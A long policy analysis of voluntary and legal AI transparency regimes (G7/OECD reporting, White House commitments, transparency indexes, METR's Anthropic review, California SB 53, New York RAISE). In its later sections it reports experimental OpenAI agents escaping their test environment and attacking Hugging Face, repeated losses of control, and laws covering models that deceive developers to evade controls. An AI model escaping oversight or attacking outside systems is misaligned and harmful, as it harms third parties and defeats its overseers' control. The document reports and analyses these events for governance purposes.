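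The code mentions explainability and interpretability only under its first action, in a list of research subjects that developers should "endeavor" to advance. A developer could therefore follow the whole code without helping Marta's supermarket explain why the model ranked her 34th.

### What a report contains

In the code, the G7 promised tools for monitoring whether developers follow it. In March 2024 G7 ministers gave this task to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025.

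The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Five concern transparency: whether the organisation publishes clear documentation of its systems, how it shares the results of risk evaluations, whether it discloses privacy policies, whether it gives information about training data, and what else it does to be transparent. No question covers whether people can find out why a system gave them a particular output.

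Organisations could take part if they were based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China met none of these conditions, so developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not report. The framework defined advanced AI so broadly that almost any organisation using modern AI in an eligible country could take part, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was one of the first to report.

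The OECD publishes every report in full, but states in its register's disclaimer that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content. Being listed does not certify that an organisation follows the code, and reporting does not count as compliance with any other framework. Organisations are also forbidden to include confidential information, so an OECD report, unlike the documentation for the EU's AI Office, can contain only what a company is willing to tell everyone, including its competitors.

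Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It may remove an organisation from its online list of participants, a mild penalty, for failing to report for more than a year, knowingly giving untrue information or acting contrary to its report. Since the OECD does not check the substance of the answers, it would normally need an outsider to find untrue information or conduct that contradicts a report.

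### Who has reported, and who has not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The reporting organizations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. A year later the total had risen only to 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group.

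On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0. It is simpler, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it. By 19 November, 35 new reports had appeared in the OECD register, bringing the total to 60.

The 60 reports come from about 44 organisations, because some have reported twice. Ten of the 35 new reports are from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no organisation in the first round. One is from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged in May had a 2026 report in the register by 19 November.

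Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both rounds, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined in 2026. Meta and xAI have never reported. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Amazon both pledged to report, but by 19 November the register had nothing from Mistral and only an October 2025 report from Amazon. The total is a poor guide to how much of advanced AI development the reports cover, because it counts a school the same as OpenAI and omits two of the largest American developers.

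The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. It has since begun a series of posts analysing the new reports, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*.

### Four answers to one question

The questionnaire asks whether an organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, "as appropriate". Four leading developers answered this question in April 2025.

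OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities, limits and test results. Anthropic's report of the same name (2025) refers to its Transparency Hub, a website. Google and Microsoft refer to similar documents.

| Developer | Answer on the sources of training data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | See the "Model Report" section of the Transparency Hub |
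| Google | Yes, in model cards and technical reports |
| Microsoft | Model cards and technical reports typically give "high level information" |
| OpenAI | System cards give general information, "at a high level" because of trade secrets |

None of the respondents names a dataset, a website or a supplier in its answer. OpenAI's answer is the most informative in one respect, because the company admits that it withholds detail and explains why. The EU's training summary, though often vague, requires more than these answers provide.

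The reports differ more elsewhere. Microsoft wrote long answers throughout, saying, for instance, that it had published 40 "Transparency Notes" on its platform services since 2019. Anthropic answered most of the 39 questions by naming the relevant part of its website. This saves a company from maintaining the same information in several places, but the website can change after the report appears. Anthropic's report describes the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the current one, so a reader who follows its references in December 2026 may find information about different models.

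The four reports include a few details about internal procedure that documents about a single model tend to leave out. OpenAI reported that a board it had set up with Microsoft reviewed certain launches before release. Anthropic reported that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Otherwise, the reports mostly collect or link to material the companies had already published. A report from a small company that has published little else is probably more informative.

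### What two reviews found

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly inform their clients through contracts. An earlier OECD post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that openness about training data was inconsistent, especially among business suppliers. The software company that sold the supermarket its ranking tool would be such a supplier. The public may therefore learn least about the systems that employers and lenders buy to help make decisions about people.

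The OECD called the framework a "quiet but significant revolution" and thought transparency was becoming normal. Its evidence came from organisations that volunteered to describe themselves, so it shows what they chose to report more reliably than what they do.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, covered non-participants as well as participants. It draws on the 24 reports available in late November 2025, 110 survey responses from people working on AI, and interviews with some of the people who had designed or used the framework. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

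The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest mixed these roles or took another approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one had described its latest model and the other had described its internal governance.

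Few organisations clearly separated what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this to the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organization do X?" and can be answered by saying that the company has a policy. They also found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny, which were best able to give detail, gave less of it and referred readers to documents of their own choosing.

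### Is reporting of this kind worth having?

A common format should make companies easier to compare. The first version largely failed to do this because every company got the same questions but could decide what its answers were about. Version 2.0 should do better because it has separate questions for developers and deployers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended this split, along with more structured answers and some quantitative measures.

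Supporters also hope that companies will improve their practices when they see competitors doing more. There is some evidence of a milder effect, as participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and managers. But outside pressure depends on readers being able to tell good practice from bad, and participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This is a reasonable worry about a voluntary scheme, since a ranking can mark down a company that admits a weakness but not one that stays away. Not ranking the reports also protects companies that disclose very little.

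The best argument for the framework is that it works across borders. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined a group that supports the Hiroshima process. Many governments have no AI law and little power to demand documents from a developer in California, but their officials can read its report for free. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider the reports in procurement. Governments could also make a good report a condition for winning public contracts, which would give companies a reason to answer fully without a new law.

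The lack of verification is harder to excuse. An organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, but nobody has to check them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result. Adding this would take the OECD almost no effort and would let readers give audited statements more weight. The OECD did not list this recommendation among the main changes in version 2.0.

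CAIDP belongs to the official group of partners that supports the process, and has welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. The reports cannot replace such a law, but they can be a useful record of what companies have said about themselves, which journalists, customers and regulators can compare with what the companies later do.

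### Canada's code for the meantime

Canada published its own voluntary code in September 2023, a month before the G7's. It asks developers of generative AI to publish information about their systems' capabilities and limitations, describe the types of training data they used, and clearly identify any system that people could mistake for a human. Unlike the G7 code, it has signatories, who commit to its measures.

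The Canadian government meant its code to apply until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then a bill before Parliament, took effect. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the government kept the code and announced more signatories that March. Cohere, OpenText and TELUS have both signed the Canadian code and reported to the OECD. The Canadian code has no public questionnaire, so the three companies' OECD reports give a fuller account of how they say they manage AI than their signatures do.

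## US developers' promises to the White House, and what they disclose

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No authority enforces these commitments, so they are a fair test of whether developers disclose information that no law requires. Researchers have since measured how much the companies tell the public, and have usually found a large gap between the most and least open companies.

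### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and pay outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. The other commitments covered marking AI-generated images and audio, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies did not promise to explain a particular output to someone like Marta. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

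Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Seven of these cover public reporting, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it reports safety evaluations. The researchers looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if its documents showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

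The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. Developers have good reason to keep security details private, but each of the three questions on this subject had a satisfactory published answer from at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, partly because half of them made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84 percent.

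All 16 companies publicly described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. They have less incentive to publish limitations, and even OpenAI received no point for reporting them.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

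Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the commitments themselves, which are three pages long and do not specify what would count as keeping them. They recommend that future commitments be tailored to what each company does, and that they state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend that companies publish a report after six months on what they have done, which the White House could easily have asked for in 2023.

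### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model.) Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the index in October 2023 with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The paper says the index aims to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release models.

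*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition, from December 2025. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the developer names its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it gives the carbon emissions from the final training run.

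For each indicator, the researchers specify what would satisfy it and give an example of a sufficient disclosure. They ask companies to submit reports, search for the information themselves if a company submits none, and discuss the scores with the companies before publishing them.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search |
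| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' search for six |

The rise in 2024 was largely due to the new procedure. In their reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took this as a sign that the index, along with other pressure, makes developers more open. That seems right for 2024, but most of the gain disappeared within a year.

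The fall in 2025 is also partly due to changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly, with DeepSeek getting 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

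But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including OpenAI, which lost 14, Meta, which lost 29, and Mistral, which lost 37. Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell to 30 percent, from 74 percent the year before. This may be the most worrying figure for a voluntary system, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines an indicator.

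Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Those that signed the EU's code of practice already have to record both for the AI Office, so they could easily publish them. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

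OpenAI did best on the White House commitments, but among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index it fell from second place to fifth. These results are compatible because many of the 30 questions about the commitments can be answered by showing that a company has some kind of programme, whereas the index usually requires the details. IBM's 95 points show that a company can supply those details and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, and the four developers that do so were much more open than the rest. The OECD found the reverse in the G7 reports, where business suppliers tended to inform their clients through contracts, so the kind of customer may matter less than the priorities of a few firms.

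### What an index of public disclosure cannot see

The index scores companies on what they disclose about themselves, whether the conduct they disclose is good or bad. A developer that pays its data labellers very little can earn a point by publishing their wages, while one that pays well but doesn't publish wages earns none. As with the EU's training summaries, a false but well-written answer could also earn the point.

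Every indicator is worth one point, so publishing the amount of water used in training counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. A developer could score 100 without being able to explain any of its model's answers, since the closest indicator is only whether users can see the model's chain of thought.

Models also change after their developers have described them. The index has indicators for version rules and change logs, but *Silent Updates* (2026) examines these changes more closely. It scores nine developers on what they disclose about changes to a model after release, and the average is 44 percent. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points out of 37, and OpenAI scored highest, with 23. Without this information, the software company behind Marta's rejection might read every document about its supplier's model and still not know whether they described the version that ranked her.

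Even honest disclosures can be hard to compare. Davies and Bearman audited what three developers publish about monitoring chains of thought, and found that Anthropic reports on faithfulness and legibility but uses its own definitions. Their audit has a similar weakness, because they scored developers from 1 to 5 but defined only the two ends of the scale. They recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent body with more access than the public, repeat the audit.

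### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The US government has obtained such access for itself, but on terms it has not published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The administration had considered making the reviews mandatory but decided against it, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*.

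Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency set the tests that determine which models qualify. A developer can then give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get early access so they can strengthen the security of important systems.

On 4 August officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but there was no plan to make the details public (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the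 president to publish the framework. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they accept that the government may have to withhold some parts for national security, but argue that the public should still know the standards and the procedure, and that sharing rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The order disclaims any intention to create a licensing requirement. But ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them temporarily from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release.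 In July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The facts strongly support its argument, but "licensing" is not quite the right word, because American developers can legally release a model without a licence. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its products for weeks will probably treat a request as an order. The secrecy makes this worse, because companies, courts and journalists cannot tell whether a request follows from the framework or from an official's dislike of the company. The EU's AI Office can also have a model taken off the market, but it acts under a published law.

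Under this arrangement, officials may learn more about new models than anyone could compile in a transparency index. The public, however, learns less about how officials use that information than it knows about the models.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

At the end of September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new promises at the White House. They signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) and give oversight staff enough power to prevent the models from hacking other systems. Outside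 evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent board-level committee is to review internal reports on how the controls are working.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it is very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. If so, this counts against relying on the agreement's independent audits as much as it counts against regulation. But an auditor can check a great deal without understanding a model's parameters, such as whether the oversight staff could stop a release and whether they ever did.

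Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the framework as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

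Compared with the 2023 commitments, the new ones target fewer companies with more similar products, and they provide for outside assessment of the controls as well as the models. Both changes are improvements by the standards of Wang and colleagues. That same week, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, which showed the need for outside assessment. A board committee that depends on internal reports might never have learned of those concerns. As of early December 2026, though, no company appears to have published an audit under the commitment, and unpublished audits do not improve public transparency.

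### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, carried out the fullest recent outside check, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the companies signed the Joint Commitment, and METR published the results on 5 November 2026.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team saw test results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's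 internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and confidential accounts. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated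 a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public sentence was likely to mislead, even though it was not false, just like the credit refusal that mentions only the late bill. An index would have counted the report as a disclosure, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. The difference also affected how the company's safety policy applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

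It was METR's second critical review that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

Readers cannot check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

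The reason is plausible. Competitors would like to know how a company has doubled its pace, and people who worry about that pace don't want to spread the details. But much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, so the public has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. The caveats also tend to get lost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that this applies only to well-specified tasks.

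METR also depends on developers to invite it. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, but not Nvidia or xAI, two of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, although METR seems to have resisted this so far, judging by its two reviews of Anthropic.

METR's terms are still a better model for the promised audits than a private report to a board, because they let the evaluator reveal that something is missing. Their main defect is that the company alone decides what to remove. In CK's case, the CJEU left that decision to an authority or a court. An American agency could decide what to remove from METR's report if Congress gave it the power.

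## California and New York: published safety frameworks become law

The Joint Commitment relies on companies to keep their word. California has required large developers by law to keep a similar promise since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both laws require them to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce the most severe risks of their models. Several developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily.

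### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models, such as misuse by bad actors. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the frameworks were due before the next summit, in France.

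That summit took place in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, included at least ten of the 16 companies: those three, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

California's legislature later gave this uneven record as a reason to act. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature calls published frameworks an industry best practice but finds that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

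### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's annual outside audits, its safety procedures before training and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53 by dropping independent audits planned from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly.

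SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

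The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

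A large developer's framework must describe how it decides that a model could be this dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Any frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these reporting requirements with a system card that contains the same information.

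Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its parameters, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must give the governor and the legislature an anonymised annual summary.

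Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They don't need prior approval from any authority, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 makes such notices compulsory, whereas METR needed an agreement with Anthropic before it could tell readers about redactions in its report.

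The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

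*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who notices a danger outside her own job may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53, but her protection is less certain if the danger breaks no law.

A large developer that violates SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum of at least 3 percent for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that ignore its transparency duties.

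Neither California nor New York requires developers to explain in these documents why a model gave a particular output. The separate state rules on automated decisions come closer to addressing this.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 sets the topics a framework must cover but mostly leaves its contents to the company. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It can change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

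Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to wait for their results before releasing it. Another promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate". Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, even though its model is no safer for the public. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise as little as possible.

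However, SB 53 makes the first developer's promise enforceable. The developer can be sued for skipping the test, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have suffered only embarrassment. If it weakens the promise in advance, it must do so publicly and give reasons. Leading developers had also published fairly detailed frameworks before the law existed, so a sudden switch to vague ones would be conspicuous. Those that signed the safety chapter of the EU code have promised more detail there anyway.

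The first alleged breach of California's law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards, against behaviour such as deception and sabotage, that the framework required at that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no sign that this one could (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

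OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

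The dispute gives both sides of the argument some support. OpenAI's framework was specific enough for outsiders to allege a breach, and the company had to defend its conduct as a matter of law. But its main defence was that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, a condition it admitted the framework did not state clearly, and a company that had promised less would not have needed a defence. The law also leaves unclear when a clarification becomes a change. If OpenAI's explanation materially modified the framework, the company had to publish a new version with a justification; otherwise, the safety report was enough.

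Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He is right that this is a low standard. It is still better for these promises to be enforceable, but California has given no agency a general power to set a minimum level of detail for them, and the law would be much stronger if one could.

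### New York's version

New York may be better placed to do this, because its law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

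Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws are similar in many respects but have important differences on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. The table's New York figures for incident reports and penalties are those Hochul announced when she signed the act.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
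| Main duties apply to | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Largely the same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some employees | No section on them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
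| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's registration rule goes furthest beyond California's law. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a required charge. It must renew the statement when the model's ownership changes or the information in it becomes materially out of date. Unlike a safety licence, the registration doesn't require the developer to show that the model is safe.

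New York's shorter deadline will matter only for events that count as incidents. The summer of 2026 showed how much California's definition leaves out.

### The attack that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A cyberattack on another company can be serious without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars of damage, and SB 53 covers deceptive models only when they materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

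Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry anyway and then, at the end of September, served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

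The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption, not SB 53. But some of its allegations are close to what SB 53 forbids, such as that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. If a court agrees, California will have punished broken safety promises under laws much older than SB 53, and any state with similar consumer protection rules could do the same without passing an AI law.

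The complaint also shows how little the state can learn from an unwilling company. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lower reporting threshold would have given officials at least a short description of each incident within days or weeks.

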